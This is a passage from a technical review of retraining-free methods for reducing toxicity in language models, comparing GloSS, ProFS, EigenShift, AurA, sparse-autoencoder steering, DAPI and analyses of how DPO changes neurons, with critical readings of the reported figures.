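GloSS reduces RTP toxicity by 44% on Qwen3-8B and 43% on Llama-3.1-8B, but raises perplexity by 7% and 15%, respectively. It outperforms ProFS on all three measures for both models. Across all six models, the reduction in RTP toxicity ranges from 38% for GPT-J to 54% for Qwen3-14B. An earlier version of the work, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and compared the method mainly with fine-tuning.

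Some of the comparisons between GloSS and ProFS are unfair to one method or the other, because Duan and colleagues chose a different starting layer for each method on four models. The starting layers match on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. On Gemma, RTP toxicity is practically equal (0.228 for GloSS and 0.231 for ProFS), but GloSS does better on the Polyglot prompts (0.215 against 0.268) and on perplexity (17.37 against 18.76). The GPT-J comparison doesn't appear to include a new run of ProFS, because the toxicity and perplexity reported for it match those in the ProFS paper to the last printed digit. ProFS samples its calibration pairs at random, so a new run would be unlikely to give identical results.

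The ablation without ranking still pools directions from all layers but skips the bad-word filter. It leaves more RTP toxicity than plain ProFS on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma2-9B, and on Llama-3.1-8B its perplexity is also worse. Pooling alone therefore doesn't seem to help much, and the filter probably accounts for most of the full method's improvement. Applying the same filter to ProFS, layer by layer, would settle this.

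Removing random directions barely changes toxicity, so the choice of directions matters. But it raises Qwen3-8B's perplexity by 30%, compared with 7% for removing the toxic ones. This is hard to explain, because 8 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain, on average, only 0.2% of any vector's squared length. The toxicity result is still convincing, since even a random edit that damages the model this much doesn't make it less toxic.

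### A rival that leaves the weights alone

Self-Examination does about as well as GloSS on both models in the table, with no real change in perplexity. The model checks whether its own draft seems harmful. If it does, the model writes another, up to three times, and then refuses to answer.

The comparison somewhat favors Self-Examination. Its perplexity can't change because it doesn't edit the weights, and a refusal counts as non-toxic even when the user wanted a harmless continuation. Duan and colleagues don't report the number of refusals. Self-Examination also needs extra passes through the model for every answer, whereas GloSS needs none after the edit. GloSS was clearly better on Gemma2-9B (0.228 against 0.276 on RTP), but on Qwen3-14B each method did better on one of the two benchmarks. These results give little reason to edit the weights if a chatbot's operator can tolerate delays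 and refusals.

Another drawback is that the edit can change the events described, as the sample outputs show. One prompt begins a woman's account of a man who "shoved his hand", and most of the unmodified models continue it as a sexual assault. After GloSS, Llama-3.1-8B has the man go through her wallet, and three other models also turn the assault into a theft or attempted theft. The toxicity scores improve greatly, but a journalist who used such a model to draft a report of a sexual assault would get an account of a different crime.

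The bad-word list may contribute to this. It favours directions that promote explicit words, and Detoxify, which scores the results, also rates swearing as toxic regardless of intent, so both could miss hatred expressed in polite language. Some of the directions also promote words that aren't abusive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the second direction's top tokens include "male" and "female" as well as a word for rape, so removing it may make the model worse at writing about men and women in general. Duan and colleagues note that other signals, such as classifier scores, could replace the word list.

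### EigenShift: changing only the output matrix

ProFS and GloSS edit many MLP layers. EigenShift, by Shaik and colleagues, edits only the output matrix, which turns the final residual stream $h$ into a score for every token. In Llama 2 this matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Singular value decomposition writes it as

$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, t_i\, u_i^{\top}.$$

In each term, the product $u_i \cdot h$ measures how strongly the stream points along $u_i$, the vector $t_i$ determines which tokens gain or lose as a result, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength of the effect. EigenShift finds the $k$ terms whose $u_i \cdot h$ increases most on average just before toxic tokens, and multiplies their singular values by a damping factor $\alpha$.

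Suppose $u_i \cdot h = 2$, $\sigma_i = 3$ and the entry of $t_i$ for some insult is 0.4. The term then adds 2.4 to the insult's score. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it adds only 1.2, so the score falls by 1.2 and the insult's unnormalised probability is multiplied by $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$.

The selection step has a flaw, at least as the paper describes it. Changing the sign of both $t_i$ and $u_i$ leaves $W$ the same, so the signs a program returns are arbitrary. But it also reverses the sign of the difference in $u_i \cdot h$, so a term strongly linked to toxicity can rank at the top or the bottom depending on the software. Ranking by the absolute value of the difference would avoid this.

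| Model | Toxicity, before → after | Reduction | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 11.13% → 4.71% | 58% | 6.23 → 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89% → 4.65% | 53% | 6.26 → 9.89 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13% → 2.33% | 79% | 6.80 → 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74% → 3.24% | 67% | 8.99 → 9.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80% → 8.01% | 9% | 22.14 → 21.97 |
| LLaMA 13B | 9.99% → 3.89% | 61% | 5.69 → 7.83 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 10.85% → 4.38% | 60% | 4.93 → 4.99 |
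| LLaMA 70B | 11.20% → 5.50% | 51% | 4.49 → 4.70 |

The edit greatly reduces toxicity on MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and Mixtral, with little change in perplexity. On LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, however, perplexity rises by 58%, far more than with ProFS or GloSS on any model in their tests. On GPT-2 XL, the edit has almost no effect.

A sweep of settings for LLaMA-2 in the appendix puts these figures in a different light. The result in the table comes from $\alpha = 0$ and $k = 1{,}024$, so it doesn't dampen selected directions but deletes a quarter of all the directions in the matrix. The milder settings that fit the paper's description achieve much less:

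| Damping factor | Terms changed | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.28% | 6.23 |
| 0.9 | 410 | 9.38% | 6.23 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 8.97% | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 7.27% | 6.76 |
| 0 | 5 | 9.42% | 6.24 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 4.71% | 9.84 |
| −1 | 5 | 9.36% | 6.24 |

Shrinking five of the 4,096 singular values by a tenth appears to remove 17% of toxicity. Deleting or reversing the same five terms gives nearly the same result, and so does shrinking 410 values. The most likely explanation is that the unmodified model's 11.13% comes from a run with somewhat different conditions, and that the edit didn't cause the drop. If the true starting point is about 9.4%, the headline reduction is 50% instead of 58%, and $\alpha = 0.9$, which Shaik and colleagues recommend as a first choice, removes at most 5%. A difference that large between runs could also explain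 the whole effect on GPT-2 XL. Rerunning the unmodified model alongside the edited ones would test this explanation.

### Does EigenShift spare the ability to recognise abuse?

Shaik and colleagues say that EigenShift suppresses toxic generation and leaves detection intact because the two occupy separate subspaces of the output matrix. In one sense, the edit can't harm detection, because it doesn't change the earlier layers. (GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score output tokens, so the edit has to be made in a separate copy used only for scoring.) But filling the output matrix with random numbers would also leave the earlier layers unchanged, so detection that is intact in this sense isn't evidence of separate subspaces.

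Users care more about whether the model can label a comment as abusive in its output. That output has to pass through the edited matrix. If the deleted terms help produce words like "racist" or "threat", the model could detect abuse internally and still fail to name it. Shaik and colleagues did not test this. Their MMLU scores changed by three points at most, but multiple-choice questions barely test the output matrix. A direct test would have each model label a few hundred toxic and harmless comments before and after the edit, and explain why some of them are offensive.

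### The settings, and how a bad choice shows

All three methods avoid gradient descent, yet each leaves its user with several decisions:

| Method | What the user chooses | Settings in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| ProFS | Calibration pairs, directions per layer, first layer | 2 directions for GPT-2, 10 for larger models |
| GloSS | Calibration pairs, word list, candidates per layer, threshold, share of variation, first layer | $\alpha$ of 1 or 2, $\eta$ of 0.75 or 0.80, first layer from 6 to 20 |
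| EigenShift | Classifier, number of terms, damping factor | 5 to 1,024 terms, factors from −2 to 0.9 |

The hardest choice in ProFS is how many directions to remove. Uppaal and colleagues begin with ScreeNot, a statistical method that estimates how many directions in a noisy matrix carry a real signal. It usually suggested two or three per layer and sometimes four or five, and they then chose the final number by cross-validation. No single number suits every layer, because the third direction is toxic in GPT-2's layer 16 but is about disclaimers and opinions in layer 14. Reading the top tokens of each direction before removing it takes a few minutes and would catch the worst mistakes. GloSS automates this check with its word list, and without the list perplexity on Qwen3-8B rises to 15.24.

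Starting the edit at too early a layer leads to higher toxicity with ProFS on GPT-2 Medium and much higher perplexity with GloSS on the Qwen3 models. A small calibration set also hurts GloSS more than ProFS. With 50 pairs, GloSS reduced toxicity on Qwen3-8B only from 0.452 to 0.428 and raised perplexity to 13.20, both worse results than with 500 pairs.

ProFS and GloSS remove the chosen directions completely. A user who finds this too harsh could try a partial edit, $I - \lambda P$ with $\lambda$ below 1.

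There is little independent evidence on how much tuning these edits need. Si and colleagues warn that such methods often require non-trivial tuning and depend heavily on good example pairs. But they did not test weight editing, because they saw it as a way of filtering toxic content and their focus was broader safety. The best outside test of ProFS is still the one Duan and colleagues ran when presenting a competing method.

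Choosing any of these settings by toxicity alone is risky. In the EigenShift sweep on LLaMA-2, reversing 1,024 terms gave by far the lowest toxicity, 0.48%, but the resulting model had a perplexity of 448,801.

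## Why silencing the most toxic neurons leaves most toxicity in place

Removing a direction from many layers changes thousands of neurons at once. It would be simpler to switch off only the few neurons whose value vectors promote abuse. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of how DPO changes GPT-2 Medium, lent support to this idea. It identified the 128 value vectors best aligned with a toxicity probe. DPO barely changed these vectors, but their neurons became less active on the 1,199 challenge prompts.

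According to the paper, DPO makes tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, and these add up to an offset $\delta$ that moves the residual stream $x$ away from the toxic neurons' key vectors $k_i$:

$$m_i = f(k_i \cdot x + k_i \cdot \delta).$$

If $k_i \cdot x = 2$ and $k_i \cdot \delta = -2.5$, the activation falls from 1.95 to −0.15. The toxic value vector is still in the model but contributes almost nothing.

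Two other experiments seemed to show that a small set of neurons determines how toxic the output is. Subtracting a multiple of one toxic value vector from the final residual stream lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO lowered it to 0.208. Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the DPO-trained model raised the score back to 0.458 and left perplexity at 23.3.

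Neither experiment tests whether silencing a few neurons would reduce toxicity as much as DPO does. Amplifying the seven neurons can make the model produce toxic text, but that doesn't mean the model normally depends on them to do so. Subtracting a vector from the residual stream cancels whatever lies along that direction, including the contributions of thousands of other neurons.

### What activation patching shows

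Yang and colleagues, who include the first author of the 2024 paper, tested the explanation with activation patching. This technique overwrites some of a model's activations with values from a different run to see how much of a change in behaviour those activations account for. They ran the original model with its toxic neurons set to their average activations after DPO, and left the other neurons unpatched. If DPO reduces toxicity mainly by quietening the toxic neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect.

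| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, unmodified | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The 256 neurons are the ones whose value vectors align best with the probe. A narrower definition, which requires a swearword, slur or sexual term among a vector's top ten tokens, left between 3 and 59 neurons per model. Patching those neurons reproduced 20% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in the other three models. The 2024 explanation came from work on GPT-2 Medium, the model it fits best.

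Patching has its own distortions. It replaces an activation that varies from token to token with a constant, so a neuron that would have spiked just before an insult no longer does. That probably removes more of the toxic neurons' influence than DPO itself does, which makes the low percentages more convincing. (The Mistral figure is uncertain for another reason. A second table in the paper gives DPO's toxicity as 0.221, which would raise the share to 18%.)

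The two papers partly agree. The 2024 paper described DPO's offset as spread across many neurons, but interpreted the offset as a way to keep the toxic ones inactive. The patching results suggest that most of the benefit comes from other neurons.

### How an "anti-toxic" neuron adds toxicity

An "anti-toxic" value vector, which points away from the probe, adds toxicity when its neuron's activation is negative, because the negative activation reverses it.

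Suppose neurons A and B are in a gated layer. Neuron A has a toxic value vector with a component of 0.5 along the probe, and its activation is 0.8, so it contributes 0.4. Neuron B has an anti-toxic value vector with a component of −0.6, and its activation is −1, so it contributes 0.6. A search for toxic value vectors would rank A near the top and B near the bottom. Silencing A leaves 0.6 of the original 1.0. Moving both activations slightly toward zero, A's to 0.6 and B's to −0.7, gives 0.30 + 0.42 = 0.72, a 28% reduction without silencing either neuron.

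Yang and colleagues took all the neurons whose contribution fell during DPO and sorted them by these two signs:

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change during DPO | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

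The 2024 explanation covers only the top row. In GPT-2 Medium, patching that group lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.407, and also patching the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.216, nearly the same as with DPO. Each of these anti-toxic neurons contributes very little, since GPT-2's activations never fall below about −0.17, but there are about 29,000 of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, only patching all four groups lowered toxicity to 0.278. Patching all four lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in the other two models.

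The groups are less informative than they look. Together they contain between 52% and 58% of all the neurons in each model, so patching them is hardly a targeted intervention. The researchers also selected these neurons because their contributions to toxicity fell after DPO. Since DPO barely changes the value vectors, a neuron's contribution can fall only if a toxic neuron's activation falls or an anti-toxic neuron's activation rises. The third column of the table therefore follows from the selection method. Across all neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and alignment with the probe was at most 0.004. DPO seems to make a huge number of small, almost random-looking changes, of which slightly more reduce toxicity than increase it.

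The probe's direction is still related to toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons whose contribution had risen, toxicity increased in all four models, to as much as 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium. But the effects of separate patches aren't simply additive. In Mistral-7B, patching about 71,000 toxic neurons with positive activations lowered toxicity only to 0.502, while patching the 256 best-aligned neurons lowered it to 0.455.

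Calling a neuron toxic also assumes that toxicity lies along one direction. In an appendix, the same team extracted three perpendicular directions from GPT-2 Medium's toxic value vectors, one for curse words, one for milder insults and one for sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors align positively with at least one of these directions and negatively with another. Choosing the three signs by coin toss would produce such a mixture in 75% of vectors, so the result suggests that most value vectors have no particular relation to these directions, rather than the conflicting roles the team inferred.

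### A 1% change to more than half of the neurons

If DPO's effect comes from small shifts in many neurons, a similar set of shifts might work without DPO. Based on this idea, Yang and colleagues built an edit that multiplies each selected neuron's activation by 0.99 or 1.01, whichever makes the neuron's contribution less toxic. For example, the factor is 0.99 for a toxic neuron with a positive activation or an anti-toxic neuron with a negative one. The edit needs only a probe and the model's ordinary activations, and it covers the best-aligned 55% to 80% of neurons.

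A 1% change can matter because the neurons' contributions largely cancel. Suppose some neurons add a total of 50 along the probe and others subtract 48, for a net contribution of 2. If the edit lowers the first total by 1%, to 49.5, and raises the second by 1%, to 48.48, the net contribution falls by almost half, to 1.02.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 measures how many tokens the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the real continuations, and higher is better:

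| Intervention | Toxicity | Log perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 |
| Probe subtracted from the final stream | 0.335 | 2.72 | 0.187 |
| 1% edit, 55% of neurons | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 |
| 1% edit, 60% of neurons | 0.183 | 2.11 | 0.193 |
| 1% edit, 80% of neurons | 0.045 | 2.19 | 0.186 |

Editing 55% of neurons matches DPO's toxicity and raises perplexity by only 2%. Editing 60% removes more toxicity than DPO but raises perplexity by 19%. The edit also lowers F1 by 13% to 14%, which the paper calls slight, while DPO lowers it by 2%. F1 is the only quality measure here that uses text the model generates, so it could reflect damage that perplexity misses.

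DPO also more than doubles perplexity in this comparison, which seems an unusually large increase. When Duan and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on fewer pairs, perplexity rose by 10% and toxicity still fell to 0.275. The edit's perplexity advantage might shrink against a better-tuned baseline.

By the arithmetic above, a 5% change to half of the neurons should have a much larger effect than a 1% change to 55% of them, but it left Llama's toxicity at 0.299, compared with 0.241 for the 1% change. The edit must therefore work partly in some other way, perhaps through its effects on later layers.

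Replacing the probe with a few word embeddings takes fewer resources but is riskier. With 60% of neurons, this version lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.258. With 80%, toxicity fell to 0.116, but log perplexity jumped to 5.82, a rise in perplexity from about 7 to 337.

### Silencing 500 toxic value vectors

Duan and colleagues tested whether silencing toxic neurons reduces toxic output in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. They ranked value vectors by cosine similarity with a toxicity probe and multiplied the activations of up to 500 of the highest-ranked vectors by factors from 0.8 down to 0. Even with all 500 set to zero, average toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3. Unmodified GPT-2 Medium scored 0.48 in the ProFS tests, which used the same prompts and classifier, so 0.08 is a reduction of about a sixth.

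Part of the reason is that many of these neurons weren't doing much. Yang and colleagues plotted the average activations of the 100 neurons in GPT-2 Medium that align best with the probe, and most were slightly negative both before and after DPO. Setting a negative activation on a toxic value vector to zero takes away a small contribution against toxicity. (An average can hide occasional strong activations, so some of these neurons may still matter on particular tokens.)

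Duan and colleagues instead emphasise that other value vectors can combine to produce the toxic direction. For example, 100 neurons might have value vectors of length 1, each with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the toxic direction. If each has an activation of 1 and their other components cancel, together they contribute 10 along the toxic direction, as much as one perfectly aligned neuron with an activation of 10. A ranking by cosine similarity would place all 100 far below that one neuron.

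This is certainly possible, because each GPT-2 Medium layer has 4,096 value vectors in a space of only 1,024 dimensions. But the same would be true of any other concept, and the experiment doesn't measure which vectors supply the remaining toxicity. Some of it could come from attention blocks or token embeddings. Most of the remaining neurons were probably contributing all along. The patching results support this, because they show that a large part of DPO's effect depends on neurons outside the top 256. The paper's word "reconstructed" instead suggests that the remaining neurons start contributing only once the toxic ones are gone.

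In another test, Duan and colleagues reversed the signs of activations so that the neurons' contributions pointed away from the toxic direction. Toxicity in Qwen3 fell to almost zero. However, they don't report perplexity for this test, and such a drastic change could easily have made the text incoherent. The result is therefore stronger evidence that signs affect toxicity than that reversing them is a useful way to reduce it.

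Work on unlearning, which trains a model to lose a specific ability, also gives a hint that toxicity is spread across layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that an approach modelled on RMU, a method that usually disrupts activations at a single layer, gave poor results for toxicity. The paper attributes the poor results to this spread and instead uses an objective that covers several layers.

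### Why AurA removes more

AurA, which damps neurons in proportion to their AUROC, roughly halved toxicity on Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. The experiments above found only small reductions, but they differ from AurA's in at least four ways.

Much of the difference between the two teams' results comes from the prompts and the statistic they used. Duan and colleagues averaged the scores of single continuations of the challenge prompts, while Suau and colleagues counted the prompts in a random sample that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25. On the toxic prompts in that sample, which are the closest equivalent to the challenge prompts, AurA lowered GPT-2 XL's score only from 0.751 to 0.679. If the 25 continuations are independent, the chance that a given continuation is toxic fell by 18%, close to the one-sixth that Duan and colleagues found for the smaller GPT-2 Medium. The match may be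 a coincidence, and the two teams used different classifiers, but there is no obvious contradiction between the GPT-2 results.

On Mistral-7B, AurA still reduced toxicity more than patching neurons did. It lowered the score on toxic prompts from 0.738 to 0.486, which by the same calculation halves the chance that a single continuation is toxic. Patching 256 neurons lowered average toxicity by only 10%.

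The number of neurons damped is an obvious explanation. Mistral-7B has about a million candidates for AurA, counting the outputs of all three MLP matrices. If 23% of them have an AUROC above 0.5, as Shaik and colleagues found for a Mistral model, AurA damps around 240,000. It changes most of these very little, much as the 1% edit does.

AurA also selects neurons by how they respond to abusive text, not by what their value vectors promote. A neuron might respond to an insult and pass on information that later layers use to continue in the same tone, even though its value vector promotes harmless words. AurA would damp this neuron, but a search by cosine similarity would miss it. AurA would not damp a neuron with a toxic value vector if the neuron doesn't distinguish toxic from harmless comments.

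Det-zero, which silences only the neurons with the highest AUROC, reduced toxicity little in GPT-2 XL and the Falcon and MPT models but worked well on Mistral-7B, lowering its toxicity score from 0.738 to 0.341 even on toxic prompts alone. So silencing can remove most of a model's toxicity if it targets the right neurons or enough of them. To test which matters, one could silence equal numbers of neurons chosen by AUROC and by cosine similarity in the same model, and score the results on the same prompts.

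### Features from sparse autoencoders

Perhaps neurons are simply the wrong unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f h_f\, d_f, \qquad h_f \ge 0.$$

Each $f$ is a feature, $d_f$ is its direction and $h_f$ is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. Ideally a feature stands for one recognisable concept. A feature's activation can't be negative, so features avoid the problem of neurons that add toxicity when their activation changes sign. Training an SAE takes gradient descent but leaves the language model's weights fixed, so methods that use one fall into the middle grade of "retraining-free".

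Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tested existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through each SAE, noted which features activated, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight toxic features per layer. They then tried ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero, and steering, which subtracts a fixed multiple of $d_f$ from the stream.

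Ablation lowered toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, but DPO did better on both models. The reductions from ablation are still respectable for so few features, given that zeroing 500 value vectors lowered toxicity by 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium, although the models differ.

Steering reduces toxicity much more than ablation does. At the highest setting, it lowered Gemma's toxicity to 0.11 and GPT-2's to nearly zero. Steering works better because it can subtract more. If a feature has an activation of 3 on one token and 0 on the next, ablation subtracts $3d_f$ from the first and nothing from the second. Steering scales the subtraction by the feature's largest activation in the SAE's training data. If that is 40, a strength of 1 subtracts $40d_f$ from every token, which also cancels toxicity that the SAE assigns to other features. Subtracting one toxic value vector from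 GPT-2 Medium's residual stream worked better than silencing 500 neurons for much the same reason.

The effect on fluency depends on the model. GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations per setting. At strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all of GPT-2's continuations were incoherent, so its near-zero toxicity there is not useful. Gemma's fluency stayed about the same. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger size or different type of SAE may explain this, but their experiments can't separate the two.

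GPT-2's scores on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed, even at a strength that ruined its writing. The largest drop was about 6%, on one benchmark. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge and mainly had trouble finding replacement words. That may be true, but the model mostly chooses between given answers in these tasks, so they don't test whether it can still write a sentence.

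Steering only when a toxic feature is active harms fluency less than constant steering does. One version steers the whole input if any token activates the feature, and another steers only the tokens that activate it. In GPT-2, both versions kept more of the text at least partly fluent, but toxicity was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with the token-level version than with the input-level one. In Gemma, both were nearly as effective as constant steering.

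Token-level steering also seems to leave the model's knowledge of abusive language intact. Goyal and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of swearwords and why slurs cause harm. The steered model gave much the same answers as the original, with some offensive words censored or garbled. They judged this by reading the answers and did not score them.

Steering was less effective with a larger dictionary. Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with 65,000 features than with 16,000. The cause is feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a large dictionary. In one known case, a feature for words starting with L split into separate features for uppercase and lowercase L. If a feature for abuse splits in the same way, steering against one piece leaves the others in place, which is also the problem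 with silencing individual neurons.

Adding up the directions of all the toxic features in a layer and steering against the sum reduced the gap to 0.01. Some of that improvement may come from steering more strongly, because the sum is usually longer than any single direction. For example, the sum of four perpendicular directions of equal length is twice as long as each of them. Comparing the sum with single directions at equal length would show how much of the gain comes from recombining the features.

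## Testing beyond the calibration data

A method's labelled examples determine which neurons, directions or features it changes. The edit may therefore miss toxic text unlike those examples and degrade harmless text that resembles them. RTP results are weak evidence about either problem, because the usual calibration comments and the test prompts are both English web text, and the classifiers that score the output were trained on similar comments.

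### Concepts and kinds of abuse that the examples lack

AurA failed to neutralise two hostile pre-prompts, which told Falcon-7B-instruct to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues say that the method needs relevant examples in the calibration set and a model with neurons that respond to the concept. If examples are missing, one can add some and recompute the AUROCs, but they tested AurA only on toxicity. Missing neurons are easy to detect in advance. If even the best neurons for "foolish" have AUROCs close to 0.5, scaling them will achieve little, however many examples one adds.

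Some kinds of toxicity are also much rarer than others in the usual data. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) used 159,571 Jigsaw comments, of which 8,449 are obscene and 7,877 insulting, but only 1,405 attack someone's identity and 478 contain threats. They suspected that a single probe trained on such data would mostly learn obscenity and insults, so they trained one for each category and a fifth for toxic comments that fit none of them. At each token, DAPI picks the probe vector most similar to the model's internal state and subtracts a multiple of it in the last layer. If none has positive similarity, it subtracts nothing.

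To compare one vector with several, they sorted RTP's challenge prompts by their main kind of toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity of the continuations, with the reduction in brackets:

| Kind of prompt | Unmodified | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 (48%) | 0.213 (53%) |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 (47%) | 0.108 (71%) |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 (41%) | 0.148 (72%) |
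| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 (32%) | 0.139 (70%) |

The single vector reduced threats by 41% and identity attacks by 32%, so the paper overstates the problem when it says the vector failed on them. Imbalance in the data can't fully explain the results, because the single vector reduced threats more than identity attacks even though threats are rarer, and using several vectors also helped a great deal with insults, which are common. Using several vectors helped least with "obscene" prompts. These are sexual and flirtatious prompts, and Jigsaw has no separate label for sexual content.

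Without the fifth vector, toxicity on the whole challenge set was 0.274, compared with 0.140 for an otherwise similar version that kept it and 0.224 for the single vector. Splitting toxicity into named categories can therefore work less well than using a single vector if the categories leave too much out.

DAPI was also less effective on other prompts. It reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity by 79% on the challenge set, but by only 37% on 2,500 examples from FairPrism, a dataset on fairness-related harms. Wikipedia perplexity barely changed (18.78 against 18.77), probably because DAPI rarely intervenes on such text. This perplexity result is therefore good evidence that DAPI is selective, but a poor measure of the quality of the text it does change. In a human evaluation on 100 prompts, four raters found DAPI's continuations about as natural as the original model's.

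Cho and colleagues tested only GPT-2 Large and XL, and DAPI falls in the middle grade of "retraining-free" because it uses trained probes. ProFS and GloSS already remove several directions, but averaging their results over all prompts could hide the same unevenness. Anyone with stored RTP outputs can check this by splitting them by category in the same way, without generating new text.

### Abuse without swearwords

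A claim that an ethnic group is poor because it doesn't value education is hateful but contains no swearword. The bad-word list in GloSS could easily miss such text. The usual test for it is ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about minority groups.

*Model Surgery* provides the most direct evidence about a weight edit. On Llama 2 7B, the edit removed 90% of the toxicity on RTP's challenge prompts but only half on ToxiGen, which tests for implicit abuse. The gap was wider on the 70B model. The edit reduces implicit abuse, but much less than the RTP figures suggest.

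Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison for DExperts, the decoding-time method. With GPT-2 Small, the share of safe outputs fell from 100% on RTP to 98.5% on ToxiGen. They call this brittleness, but the drop is small and hard to interpret. Unmodified GPT-2 already gave safe outputs about 96% of the time on non-toxic RTP prompts, and they didn't test it on ToxiGen. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, at up to 30 tokens instead of 20. Perspective, which scored the outputs, often misses implicit hate, so the true share of unsafe outputs may be higher.

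A better test would run the original and edited models on the same ToxiGen prompts, then have human readers and a classifier trained on implicit hate score both sets of outputs.

### Other languages

English calibration data would be enough for every language if a model represented abuse in a form that all its languages share. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* found some evidence of this in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. Of the neurons for the 100 value vectors best aligned with an English probe, 36 had positive average activations on English prompts. One of these vectors promotes sexual words in English, Spanish, Italian and Russian. Lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, produced the large drop in toxicity across 17 languages mentioned earlier.

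The mGPT result is surprising because silencing 500 neurons in GPT-2 Medium did so little. The difference is probably because the mGPT experiment added a negative offset to each activation instead of multiplying it by a factor. Like steering along SAE features, this subtracts a fixed vector at every token, so it can remove much more than silencing does. The main results for this intervention don't include perplexity, so its effect on the model's writing is unclear.

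DPO on English pairs also transferred well in the same study. In mGPT, the average chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least. The size of the benefit correlated (0.73) with how similarly the model represents English and the other language, measured by how often, across 200 toxic prompts, the model's internal vector for a translated prompt is closest to the vector for its English original. This measure could warn users that an English edit is unlikely to work in a given language. But the correlation accounts for only about half of the variation, and nobody knows yet whether it holds for closed-form edits.

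Dong and colleagues obtained much worse results with gradient-based edits. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests in nine languages. Edits made in English mostly failed to work in other languages. The main exception was Qwen2-7B edited with DINM. For the other models, DINM often worked poorly in Bengali and Hindi even when the edit used examples in those languages.

The two studies measure different behaviour, so they may not conflict. Dong and colleagues test whether a model refuses harmful requests placed inside jailbreak prompts, while the mGPT study measures toxic continuations. The mGPT study notes that earlier work found poor transfer for refusals. It also covers only languages that Perspective can score, which excludes many languages with little training data.

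Neither study used AurA, ProFS or GloSS. Multilingual testing of representation edits is at an early stage, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026). RTP-LX is a suitable benchmark. It adapts RTP-style prompts to 28 languages and includes harm labels from native speakers. Dan and colleagues also recommend testing with prompts that mix languages or write one language in another's script, because these can defeat safety measures that work in each language separately.

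### Images

Adding images to the input can make a text-based calibration fail in a way that toxicity scores don't reveal. *SGM* tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. One version applied AurA factors computed from text alone. The other, SGM itself, used the same formula but computed the AUROCs from image-text examples. The benchmark for harmful replies was MM-SafetyBench, on which the unmodified model's harmful rate was about 45%. MM-Vet measured general skill with images:

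| | AurA, text calibration | SGM, image-text calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 6% | 6% |
| Median length of a reply | 23 tokens | 88 tokens |
| Replies shorter than 50 tokens | 161 of 313 | 3 of 313 |
| Share of MM-Vet score kept | 78.7% | 92.9% |

The two interventions score equally well on the rate of harmful replies, but the text-based version cut more than half of its replies short. A reply of a few words has less room to be harmful, so the 6% rate may make this version look safer than it is. Reply length is easy to measure, and every evaluation of a chat model should report it.

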